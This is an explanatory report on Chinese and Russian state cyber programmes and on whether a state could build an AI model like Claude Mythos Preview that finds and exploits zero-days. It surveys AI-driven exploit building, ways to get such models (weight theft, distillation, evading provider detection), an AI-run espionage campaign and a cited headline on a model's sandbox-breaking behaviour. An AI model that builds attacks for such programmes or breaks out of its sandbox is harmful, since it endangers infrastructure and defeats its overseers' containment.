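# State cyber programmes and whether a state could train a frontier vulnerability-finding AI model

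## What a state would be trying to build

Many governments run cyber programmes, in which military and intelligence units, often working with private contractors, break into computer systems in other countries. Western governments blame China, Russia, North Korea and Iran for a large part of the serious intrusions they make public. Such programmes have always depended on a small supply of very skilled people. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced a model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks with little human help. If one of those four states could train a model like that, it would depend much less on its few experts. Whether it could, and whether controls on chips, computing power and models would stop or slow it, depends first on what it would have to build.

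### Flaws, exploits and operations

Suppose a firm sells a program that hospitals use to book appointments. The front page requires a password, but the programmers forgot to protect an inner page that prints patients' letters, so anyone who finds that page can read them. This mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not allow. Until the firm notices the mistake, it is also a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. An outsider who writes a small program to collect all the letters has built an exploit, a working program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Once the firm finds the flaw and releases a fix, it is no longer a zero-day, but hospitals that have not installed the update are still exposed.

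In real software, turning a flaw into an exploit usually takes much more work. Operating systems and web browsers have several layers of defence, and a single vulnerability often lets an attacker take only one small forbidden action, so an exploit may have to combine three or four vulnerabilities. The attacker then has to get the exploit to the target, move from the first machine to the ones that matter, and avoid being noticed by the people watching the network before copying or breaking anything. These later stages can involve dozens of steps and take human experts hours to weeks, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models.

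States use cyber operations for different purposes. A spy service wants to read a foreign ministry's mail for years without anyone noticing. A government under sanctions may want money, and can steal it from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges. Other operations aim at disruption, such as wiping an enemy's computers or cutting off its electricity. A military may also break into a power grid in peacetime and leave it running, keeping the access for a later war. Zero-days best suit operations that need long-term access, because the defender has no fix to install.

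Zero-days are scarce for two reasons. First, finding exploitable flaws has been the most resource-intensive step of an attack, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's digest *Anthropic unveils autonomous cyber-vulnerability discovery tool* (2026), and it has taken time and expertise that few people have. Second, each time an attacker uses a zero-day, a defender may spot it and tell the software's maker, whose fix then makes months of work worthless against anyone who installs it. A programme therefore has reason to save its zero-days for targets that justify using them, and to use flaws that already have a fix elsewhere. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that a large share of real-world harm comes from those older flaws. A model that builds exploits quickly would help a state use both kinds of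 flaw.

### The April 2026 announcement

Carlini and colleagues work at Anthropic, and their paper came out on 7 April 2026, the day the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. Anthropic said it would not release the model to the public, and instead offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own systems before anyone else had a comparable model, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for this work. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that what worried the company most in its own testing was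 the model's ability to turn a flaw into a complete attack.

Anthropic said that over a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It said one had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It also reported that engineers with no security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. In Anthropic's tests on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, its previous best model produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. The test setting lacked some of the browser's defences.

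Carlini and colleagues also reported that the model found many flaws in the core of Linux, the system that runs most of the world's servers. An attacker could trigger many of these flaws remotely, but after several thousand scans the model had not managed to exploit any of them that way. It did build exploits that give an ordinary user of a Linux machine full control of it.

Outsiders could check little of this, because more than 99% of the flaws had no fix yet and Anthropic was keeping their details secret. The AI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, whom ASPI quotes, called the language "purposely vague" and asked for the rate of false alarms. Bruce Schneier and David Lie made the same complaint in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, saying the public had seen only selected successes. Anthropic did report that hired experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89%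 of 198 cases, but readers cannot tell from that figure how many worthless reports came before those 198. If a model raises thousands of false alarms, a state still needs a staff of experts to sort them, and it is short of experts.

Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates two skills that the announcement had not distinguished. The model was a clear jump in building exploits, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Its gain in finding flaws was harder to establish. Reports of serious vulnerabilities rose sharply in April and May at participating organisations, but so did spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The security company AISLE claimed that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of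 the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already examined.

A Mythos-class model is a general AI model that finds and exploits zero-days about as well as Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026. Its ability to exploit them was what set Mythos Preview apart. The standard used here is the version that the Glasswing partners received. Some early comparisons used a weaker internal version, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported in May that the partners' version completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. That network was small and had nobody defending it.

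### A yardstick that the leaders have passed

The April level is no longer the best available. In June Anthropic gave the Glasswing members a successor, Mythos 5, and put a version of it with stronger safeguards on general sale. In October it began moving the members into a wider programme in which security professionals apply for one of three tiers of access. Mythos 5.2 was out by November, and a Mozilla engineer quoted in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) said it had roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures.

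The largest step came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. In December AISI reported that the models had taken over a much better protected simulated network in every completed run, although its designers had not planted a route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended. AISI nonetheless considers the result "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). OpenAI's own threshold for "Critical" cyber ability is higher. A model meets it if, for example, it can develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention.

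A state that reached the April level now would therefore still be well behind, and its model would be less useful than it would have been in April. Defenders have been searching the same software with better models, and the Mozilla engineer said that each round had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". But this applies only to software whose owners have such a model and use it. Schneier and Lie wrote that the first partners mostly did not cover industrial control systems, regional banks or the software inside medical devices. They thought Mythos Preview would probably also be weaker on such unfamiliar code, unless the person directing it knew the field. A state can hire people who do, so it could still find plenty to attack with an April-level model.

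### How developers make such a model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and training means adjusting them. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing and program code, adjusting the parameters slightly after each prediction. The model gradually learns grammar, facts and how programs work. Anthropic pretrained Mythos Preview on a mix of public internet data, other datasets and machine-generated text, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the company's technical documentation.

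The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted towards attempts that score well. Programming suits this method because a computer can run the code to test whether it works. Developers get a growing share of their progress from training done after the first stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international scientific assessment. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It determines how many chips a developer needs and for how long.

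The state would then run the finished model in a scaffold, software that splits up the work, gives the model tools and checks its results. Anthropic's scaffold was simple. Many copies of the model worked separately on parts of one program, and another copy discarded trivial reports. A state with competent programmers could write something similar, so building the model is the hard part.

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its hacking skills, which came out of general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. For a state planner, this is probably the most important point in their paper. It is a developer's claim about its own product, but AISI sees the same pattern across the industry, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports. If it is right, the known way to get a Mythos-class model is to build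 a first-rate general model, with all the expense that involves. It also means that a country whose companies build such models for commercial reasons will get the hacking ability too, whether or not its government asked for it.

A state could take a weaker general model and train it intensively on security tasks alone, which may be cheaper. For many flaws, a machine can check almost perfectly whether the model has succeeded. The evidence from Anthropic and AISI doesn't rule out this approach, since neither set out to test it.

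### Training, obtaining, running

"Could Iran get a Mythos-class model?" is really three questions, and the answers can differ.

One question is whether a state could train the model from scratch. That takes electricity, data, a large number of chips, and engineers who have done similar work before. Training from scratch is the hardest of the three routes, and the one that export controls on chips address most directly.

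Another question is whether the state could get the capability another way. It could download an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. It could use distillation, training its own model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. It could also steal a leading model's parameters, or use another developer's model through an ordinary account for as long as the provider doesn't notice. How useful an open-weight model would be depends on the lag, the number of months between a leading model's release and the release of a rival that performs equally well on the same tests. A state that can wait that long doesn't need to train a model itself. AISI put the lag for open-weight models in cyber tests at four to seven months in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

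The state would also need enough chips to run the model at scale. Finding a flaw can take many runs. The OpenBSD flaw turned up in a campaign of about a thousand runs that cost under $20,000. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. Any government could afford one such campaign, but searching all the software an adversary depends on, month after month, takes a standing supply of chips. A state with a stolen model and few chips would have to choose its targets carefully.

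People who argue about controls often answer one of these questions and take the others as settled. A limit on chip sales may keep a country from training a leading model without stopping it from downloading one. A company can protect its model's parameters from theft, but the country's own laboratories may still catch up through legitimate research. A state with both the model and the chips still has to carry out the operation. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's researchers as saying that an attacker would have to gain initial access and then avoid or outpace the defenders. Established cyber programmes have years of practice at both.

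### The kinds of evidence

No government has published a plan to build such a model for its hackers, so the case has to rest on indirect evidence.

Leaked documents and criminal indictments identify units and contractors and sometimes give prices, but they show a programme as it was years earlier, and only the part that someone leaked or a prosecutor chose to charge. Attribution, a public finding that a named state or unit carried out a cyber operation, is similarly limited because governments publish when it suits them and withhold most of the evidence. Reports of state hackers using AI come largely from the companies whose models the hackers used, and those companies cannot see what a state runs on its own machines.

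The most reliable numbers come from tests of models, though most of these tests use simulated networks that are easier than real ones. Estimates of training compute can be several times too high or too low because they depend on assumptions about what developers keep secret. Chip counts miss smuggled chips and easily miss remote access (renting computing power from chips in another country). Information about training data and specialists comes mainly from published work, and military laboratories publish little.

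Accusations of copying usually come from the company that says it was copied. That company has a commercial interest and can seldom show how much ability the copier gained. Enforcement records include only the smuggling that officials caught, so a rise in cases can mean more smuggling or better policing.

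## China's cyber programme: leaks, indictments and laws

Beijing does not admit to hacking other countries, so outsiders have learned about its programme from leaks, US indictments, warnings by Western agencies and China's own published regulations. The regulations may matter most for the question of AI models, because they give the state a claim on software flaws that Chinese companies and researchers find, whatever tools they use.

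### Who does the hacking

Three parts of the Chinese state run cyber operations. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is the civilian intelligence service, and its provincial bureaus run their own operations. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) is the national police and is particularly interested in dissidents. The military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has had a separate Cyberspace Force since April 2024, when it broke up an organisation that had combined cyber, electronic and space warfare.

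The provincial bureaus often work through companies. In 2021 the Justice Department charged four Chinese nationals working with the MSS. Three were officers in its Hainan bureau who allegedly managed hackers through a front company. Other contractors are real businesses. Many of China's early patriotic hackers later founded security firms or built the security teams of companies such as Tencent and Huawei, according to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank.

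*From Vegas to Chengdu* (Benincasa, 2024), a study for the Swiss university ETH Zurich, divides China's hackers into two groups. Elite researchers win hacking contests and find new flaws, but there is usually no clear evidence tying them to state operations. Contracted hackers carry out the break-ins and rarely appear at contests. Benincasa suggests that the contractors may be less skilled, at least against Apple, Google and Microsoft products, but calls the evidence for this "rather thin". If the division is right, China's best flaw-finders and its operators mostly work for different employers, and the state has to get flaws from the researchers to the contractors.

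The military is the least visible part of China's cyber programme. US prosecutors charged five PLA officers with hacking in 2014, but the Cyberspace Force has had no leak like the one from the contractor i-Soon.

### What i-Soon sold

In February 2024 an unknown person posted internal files from the contractor Anxun Information Technology, known as i-Soon, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The files showed that the company was deeply involved in state espionage. A year later the Justice Department (2025) announced charges against eight i-Soon employees and two Ministry of Public Security officers for hacking between about 2016 and 2023.

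According to prosecutors, i-Soon sometimes hacked targets chosen by an MSS or MPS office. At other times its staff broke into systems on their own initiative and then looked for a buyer, offering the stolen data to at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries. The company charged between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it got into, and took in tens of millions of dollars. It also sold hacking tools and taught police officers to hack without its help.

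Two further indictments, unsealed the same day, accuse two freelancers, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, of breaking into American companies, law firms and local governments for profit from 2013 onwards. Zhou allegedly used i-Soon to sell some of what Yin stole. Data that the Chinese government didn't want went to other customers. Prosecutors also tie Yin to the late 2024 break-in at the US Treasury.

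The leak and the indictment give rather different pictures of i-Soon. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) noted that the leaked files mainly showed the firm targeting governments such as those of India, Taiwan and Mongolia, with little on the United States. The indictment focuses on Chinese dissidents living in America, American news outlets and the Defense Intelligence Agency. American prosecutors look for crimes with American victims, so neither source gives a fair sample of i-Soon's work. All the defendants are at large, so no court has tested the charges.

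Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost about twice i-Soon's lowest price for an inbox, so even a single bureau could pay for a similar search if it had access to a good enough model.

More recent cases involve contractors with better tools. In August 2026 US officials seized three internet domains belonging to QTFY, a group that worked out of a Nanjing company and included former members of China's military. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* says the group used several zero-days in Ivanti software in September 2024 to enter three Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health, among others. Its scanning system contained more than 200 exploits and ran over two million scanning and attack tasks on one day in 2024. Prosecutors say the group's customers included the MSS and the PLA, according to The Blaze's opinion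 column *China's hackers are hiding in plain sight* (2026). The column adds that the public evidence does not show a breach at every organisation on the list of targets.

QTFY had been active for more than eight years, and the FBI had been investigating it since at least 2019. In October 2026 US and allied agencies warned about another contractor, Integrity Technology Group. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* (2026) reports that the company builds tools, hosts infrastructure and breaks into networks around the world. It is not known how many such firms remain undiscovered.

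QTFY's numbers also show that a contractor could automate attacks on a huge scale without an advanced AI model. Ordinary software can try a known exploit against millions of machines, but it can't find new flaws, and a contractor working at this pace always needs more of them.

### The 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, Chinese law has helped the state collect those flaws. Companies doing business in China must report a vulnerability in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within 48 hours of discovering it. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a fix exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and they may not publish code that demonstrates an attack. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) still lists the 48-hour duty.

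Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, traced where the reports go. Suppose a Chinese researcher finds a flaw in a company's firewall and tells the company:

1. The company has two days to enter the flaw in MIIT's database, very likely before it has a fix.
2. MIIT must share the entry with the MPS and with CNCERT/CC, the national team that responds to computer emergencies.
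3. CNCERT/CC runs a database of its own and sends its contents to partner organisations, so that they can protect their customers.
4. The partners include the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau, a PLA contractor called TopSec, and a university centre that studies both attack and defence.

Each of these steps has a plausible defensive purpose. Cary told The Record that the arrangement was like the US government making companies report flaws to its civilian cyber defence agency, then telling the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) to become partners in that agency's database.

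The ministry seems to enforce the rule. In late 2021 a researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and told its maintainers privately, as is normal in the industry. The Atlantic Council reported in a separate study that MIIT then suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the firm had not told the ministry promptly.

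An older route takes vulnerabilities directly to the MSS, which runs a database supplied by private companies. The number of member firms grew from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023. A top-tier firm must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso added up the minimum requirements for all members and got 1,190 researchers and 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical.

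The figure of 1,955 comes from the membership rules, though people often quote it as a count of actual flaws. Outsiders don't know whether the firms meet their quotas, exceed them or fill them with trivial bugs. The MSS database doesn't credit any of its public entries to the member firms.

### Does the state attack with these flaws?

Cary and Del Rosso think the MSS "almost certainly" evaluates the flaws it receives for offensive use. Their evidence is circumstantial, though some of it is quite good. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found statistical signs that the MSS had held back dangerous flaws from publication while its hackers used them. The ministry later removed the old data from its website. Microsoft saw Chinese groups using more zero-days in the first year of the 48-hour rule and called the rule a likely cause, but Cary and Del Rosso point out that less than a year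 of data is too little to establish a trend.

They also looked at flaws in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations. CNCERT/CC's database published a few hundred of these a year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. If MIIT had been telling the manufacturers about flaws, entries should have appeared once fixes came out, so the two authors infer that at least some manufacturers never heard about them. One foreign company told them it was submitting its own flaws to the Chinese system and getting nothing back.

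None of this evidence traces a single flaw from a compulsory report to an attack. Outsiders can't inspect the MIIT database, because only Chinese citizens with a Chinese telephone number can use it, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m.

Benincasa's figures do not show the drop in Chinese researchers' reports to foreign companies that would be expected if the rule had diverted flaws away from them. Reports to Microsoft rose from an average of 18 a month in 2017–2020 to 22 in 2021–2023. Reports to Apple rose from 6 to 11, although that count stops in January 2022, and reports to Google's Android programme held steady at about 19. The Chinese government could still get an early look at flaws that researchers also report to Microsoft, but the advantage may be short. Cary and Del Rosso cite an estimate by the security company Mandiant that makers took nine days on average to fix a reported flaw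 in 2018–2019.

Because of this rule, controls on chips or models might not keep these capabilities from the MSS. If a Chinese company trained a Mythos-class model for commercial reasons and used it to check its own products, it would have to report the flaws it found to MIIT within two days. Cary and Del Rosso read the Alibaba case as a sign that the duty also covers flaws in other companies' code. The intelligence services could then receive the flaws without having the model, and the state might also use the accumulated reports to train its own model.

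### Contests and the few people who win them

Hacking contests give the state another source of flaws. At Pwn2Own, an international competition, participants win money by breaking into popular products, and the products' makers learn how. Chinese teams took 13% of the prize money in 2014 and 79% a few years later. Then in 2017 the MPS stopped Chinese researchers from travelling to such events. That same year, the head of Qihoo 360, one of China's largest security companies, said that vulnerabilities were "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China".

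China started its own competition, the Tianfu Cup, in 2018. Apple later patched an iPhone flaw that attackers had used through websites with content about the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in China. A contestant had won a prize for the same flaw at the Tianfu Cup, and the government allegedly acquired it for spying before Apple heard of it, according to The Conversation. The i-Soon leak also hints that flaws from the contest may have been used for spying. In one exchange that Benincasa reproduces, the company's chief executive discusses whether i-Soon could get flaws from the contest, though he was evidently unsure that it could.

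The contest's organisers used to publicise its results, and in 2021 they paid out $1.9 million for attacks on targets including Windows, Apple's iOS and Chrome. Briefly's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy* (2026) quotes Natto Thoughts, a research group that follows Chinese hacking, as saying that the contest returned in January 2026 after a two-year break, with the MPS as organiser. VPNCentral's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy* (2026) puts the new prize pool at about $140,000 and reports that the official website went offline after the event. 360 says its own AI tools helped it win.

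SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports Benincasa's argument, made in Natto Thoughts, that the reporting law may matter more than the quality of those tools, because the findings go to the state either way. This is an inference from the law and the contest's new organiser. Nobody has published a list of what the contestants found in 2026 or who received the findings. Some of them may be more useful for defence or domestic surveillance than for spying abroad, because Chinese contests had already begun to include more Chinese phones, cars and computers among their targets (Insurance Journal, 2025).

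*From World Champions to State Assets* (Benincasa, 2024) argues that few people can find serious flaws in American products. Benincasa was responding to an FBI director's statement that Chinese hackers would outnumber the bureau's cyber staff by 50 to 1 even if all the staff worked only on China. One researcher, Yuki Chen, was responsible for 68% of the flaws that his team at 360 reported to Microsoft. When he moved to a new company, Cyber Kunlun, in 2020, 360's reports fell steeply and Cyber Kunlun's rose sharply.

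The Chinese state has wanted to automate such work since long before Mythos. In 2017 China launched the Robot Hacking Games, a series of state-backed contests for software that finds, exploits and repairs vulnerabilities automatically. A US government competition the year before prompted them, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The head of 360 called the technology an "assassin's mace", a Chinese term for a weapon that lets a weaker side overcome a stronger one. The contests began before current language models existed, so they are weak evidence of whether China can build a good enough model.

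### Volt Typhoon: access for a later war

Microsoft gives hacking groups that it links to China names ending in "Typhoon". In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners warned that one of these groups, Volt Typhoon, had broken into many communications, energy, transport and water networks on the US mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases. They said it had stayed in some of them unnoticed for over five years. OODA Loop's *US Says China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers ‘Pre-Positioning’ for Cyberattacks Against Critical Infrastructure* (2024) summarises the agencies' judgement that the group was preparing to disrupt services in a future conflict.

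The judgement about its purpose rests mainly on where the hackers went and what they took. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, said his firm had tracked a closely matching group into American utilities in 2025, as far as the systems that control industrial equipment. He said in a briefing reported by SoylentNews (2026) that the information the group took had no value as intellectual property and was useful only for disruption. This is persuasive, but nobody has published an order to attack, and a military that wants options will prepare far more attacks than it carries out.

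In October 2026, Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, described a network of hacked routers and other devices that Volt Typhoon had used for about three years to hide its most sensitive work. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) reports that the group exploited zero-days in software that companies use to manage whole networks from one place. Taking over such a system lets an intruder skip most of the slow work of moving from machine to machine, and leaves fewer traces.

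Lumen confirmed at least four zero-days and suspected a fifth. Most targets were US government bodies, defence contractors and universities with defence ties, concentrated in Hawaii, California and Texas, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026). The lead researcher warned against treating the observations as complete, because the hackers built and took down their connections every day.

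Volt Typhoon's associates also use publicly known flaws. Dragos described a partner group that studies newly announced flaws in devices at the edge of a network, attacks those devices within 48 hours, and then hands over the access. A Mythos-class model could help less skilled groups exploit such flaws before they are patched.

### Salt Typhoon: ordinary spying on a large scale

Salt Typhoon collects intelligence. In late 2024 US officials disclosed that it had broken into several of the largest American telephone companies and gained access to call records and to systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. In a joint advisory in August 2025, the United States and twelve allied countries named three Chinese companies as suppliers to the PLA and the MSS. They said that stolen telecoms, hotel and transport data could help Chinese intelligence track people around the world.

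The advisory also said that the hackers were very successful with publicly known vulnerabilities, and that investigators had not seen them use a zero-day. Many telephone companies evidently had not installed their updates, so one of the most damaging espionage campaigns on record apparently needed no unknown flaws. A Mythos-class model would help hackers most against targets that do install updates.

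### Denials, accusations and the minister's article

China's government rejects all of this. Its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Centre said in 2024 that American agencies had invented the Volt Typhoon story to win bigger budgets. In April 2025 police in Harbin accused three people of hacking the Asian Winter Games for the NSA. That October the MSS said the NSA had broken into China's National Time Service Centre, which keeps the country's official time. Readers cannot check much of the evidence for these claims or for those in American advisories.

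China denies responsibility for Volt Typhoon, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The American side took their remarks as an admission.

In September 2026 the head of the MSS, Chen Yixin, wrote in the journal of China's internet regulator that Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber attack and defence (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He wrote that some countries and organisations could now find vulnerabilities in bulk and link them into attacks automatically, and that this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

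Chen also complained about foreign technology controls and closed models, and called for more Chinese research on computing chips, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*. A spy chief can gain money and influence at home by playing up foreign threats, so the article is better evidence of what the ministry wants people to hear than of what it privately believes. Still, it shows that the MSS was following these models by name within months of their release and regarded them as a strategic problem. The founder of 360, who was also promoting his company's product, had already said in June that such a weapon "cannot be held only by others".

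Chen said nothing about China's use of AI in attacks, although Anthropic had attributed a largely AI-run espionage campaign in 2025 to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The court papers don't cover it either, because the charges against i-Soon cover events only up to 2023, before any model could do this work. Prosecutors also have little reason to describe a laboratory that has not yet attacked an American victim.

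Earlier in 2026 Recorded Future News reported on leaked technical documents that appeared to show a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, and possibly for training AI to assist in them. If the documents are genuine, someone in the Chinese system is preparing AI for offensive work. But such a platform costs far less than a frontier model, and a state could use it just as well with a model that someone else had trained.

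## Russia, North Korea and Iran: attributions and sanctions

Most public knowledge of the Russian, North Korean and Iranian programmes comes from attributions, sanctions notices and security companies' accounts of particular break-ins. Outsiders have far less material from inside these programmes than they have for China, where they can read the regulations and i-Soon's price list. The available documents describe what hackers did to a victim, but seldom how a programme finds the flaws it exploits or what research it pays for, which would be better evidence of whether the state could train a model.

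### Russia

Three Russian agencies run cyber operations. Military intelligence (GRU) carries out most of the known destructive attacks. The foreign intelligence service (SVR) prefers long-running, covert spying. The Federal Security Service (FSB) works mainly inside Russia, but some of its units hack abroad. One of them, Center 16, has a long record of breaking into energy companies. The agencies don't always coordinate. In 2016, two groups of Russian hackers were inside the US Democratic Party's network at the same time, apparently without knowing about each other.

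The SVR's best-known operation came to light in December 2020. Its hackers had put malicious code into an update of network software made by the American firm SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and from these the hackers chose nine federal agencies and around a hundred companies to spy on. A later break-in took much less skill. In January 2024 Microsoft said the same group had reached its senior managers' email after guessing the password of an old test account.

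Ukraine has suffered the worst of the GRU's attacks. Unit 74455, which security companies call Sandworm, cut off power to about 230,000 people there in December 2015. In 2017 it released NotPetya, a destructive program that reached its first victims through Ukrainian accounting software and then spread around the world, partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, GRU hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

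Sandworm has since targeted the Ukrainian economy. The Insider's *GRU-linked hackers wiped data at Ukrainian grain company after two-month intrusion* describes one case, which the Slovak security company ESET investigated. A group called UAC-0099 got into a grain company's network in July 2025 by phishing, which means tricking someone into opening a harmful file or giving away a password. It then handed its access to Sandworm, which erased the company's data in September with an ordinary deletion tool. The hackers used previously unseen remote-control software, but they didn't need a zero-day to get in.

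The largest recent Russian attack outside Ukraine used similarly ordinary means. On 29 December 2025, during a cold spell with snowstorms, hackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, lists these targets in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) and compares the attack to arson. The hackers got in through remote-login gateways that the operators had left open to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026). CERT Polska found two different wipers, which are programs that destroy data.

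The attack did not interrupt electricity or heat. Euromaidan Press' *Poland traces December cyberattacks on 30 energy sites to Russian spy agency* reports that security software blocked the wiper at the heat and power plant. In August 2026, just over six months after its first report, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the campaign had also hit a second heat and power plant in December 2025. The hackers had used a private mobile-data network there, a route that investigators had not seen before and took more than three months to work out.

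Russian agencies also draw on criminals and private firms. In 2017 the Justice Department charged two FSB officers and two criminal hackers over the theft of data on about 500 million Yahoo accounts. Documents leaked in 2023 from NTC Vulkan, a Moscow contractor, included plans for a platform where trainees could rehearse attacks on transport and energy systems. Russia can buy exploits as well. In October 2025 a former manager at the American defence contractor L3Harris pleaded guilty to selling at least eight components of secret hacking tools to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government.

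Some criminals also use zero-days. In July 2025, a group that overlaps with the Russian crime ring Evil Corp used a zero-day for the first time to break into its victims, according to *Look What You Made Us Patch*, the yearly review by Google's threat intelligence group (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). Another Russian group, which mixes crime with espionage, seems to have used the same flaw in the same period. Outsiders can't tell whether the two groups found it separately or got it from the same supplier.

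Russia's own state hackers also use zero-days. Pawn Storm, a group that Western governments tie to the GRU, used one in Microsoft Office at the start of 2026, according to Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026). But much of the damage described above came from guessed passwords, phishing and old flaws, so a shortage of zero-days has probably not been Russia's main constraint.

### How investigators reach an attribution

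Investigators usually start with traces such as malicious programs, the addresses of the servers that controlled them, and the hours when the hackers were typing. They group intrusions that share enough of these traits into a cluster and give it a name, such as Sandworm. Linking a cluster to a particular agency takes other evidence. Sometimes a hacker has registered a server with a personal email account, but often the link comes from intercepted messages or informants, which governments rarely disclose. Ministers then decide whether to name the state publicly.

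Investigators agree that Russia was behind the Polish attack but disagree about which agency carried it out. CERT Polska blamed a cluster linked to the FSB's Center 16, while ESET and Dragos attributed it with moderate confidence to Sandworm, which belongs to the GRU (The Hacker News, 2026). CERT Polska relied heavily on the servers and network equipment behind the attack, while ESET relied on the wiper's resemblance to earlier Sandworm programs. Neither kind of evidence is conclusive, because hackers can share or copy programs and take over equipment that someone else was already using. CERT Polska noted that nobody had publicly tied the FSB cluster to a destructive attack before. If it is right, a group known for spying on energy companies has started trying to sabotage them. The exact agency matters less than the country for the question of what a state could build.

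Many attacks never lead to formal attribution or sanctions. In the autumn of 2026, someone attacked refrigeration units in European supermarkets and spoiled millions of euros' worth of frozen food. People suspected Russia, but the Kremlin denied responsibility, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Denies It's Behind Freezer Attacks at European Supermarkets* (2026). Such suspicion is very weak evidence of Russian capability, because a criminal gang or a teenager might also be able to switch off a badly protected freezer.

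Sanctions are a more formal kind of attribution, because the EU must give reasons for a listing and the target can challenge them in court. On 16 November 2026 the EU listed 30 people and two organisations. According to the Council of the EU's *Russia’s FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026), one of the organisations had attacked government bodies, critical infrastructure and companies in Ukraine, the United States and the EU. Martin (2026) reports in *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* that it was a pro-Russian hacktivist group, meaning hackers who present themselves as political volunteers.

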